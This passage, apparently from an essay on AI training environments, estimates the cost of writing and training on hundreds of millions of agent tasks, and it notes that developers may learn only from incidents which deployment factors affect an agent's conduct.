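It also assumes that doubling is affordable. Writing 205 million tasks at six cents each would cost about $12 million. Training on them once would cost about $490 billion at Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 per task, or about $2 billion at $10 per task, the low end of Redwood Research's range for hard programming tasks. Computing gets cheaper, but longer tasks need more of it. Developers also retire tasks that a model has mastered, in some cases when it succeeds about 70 percent of the time, so part of each year's production only replaces old environments.

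Finally, the comparison assumes that developers add each new factor to the suite as soon as it appears in deployment. But they first have to notice that the factor matters, and when it affects an agent's conduct, they may learn this only from an incident.
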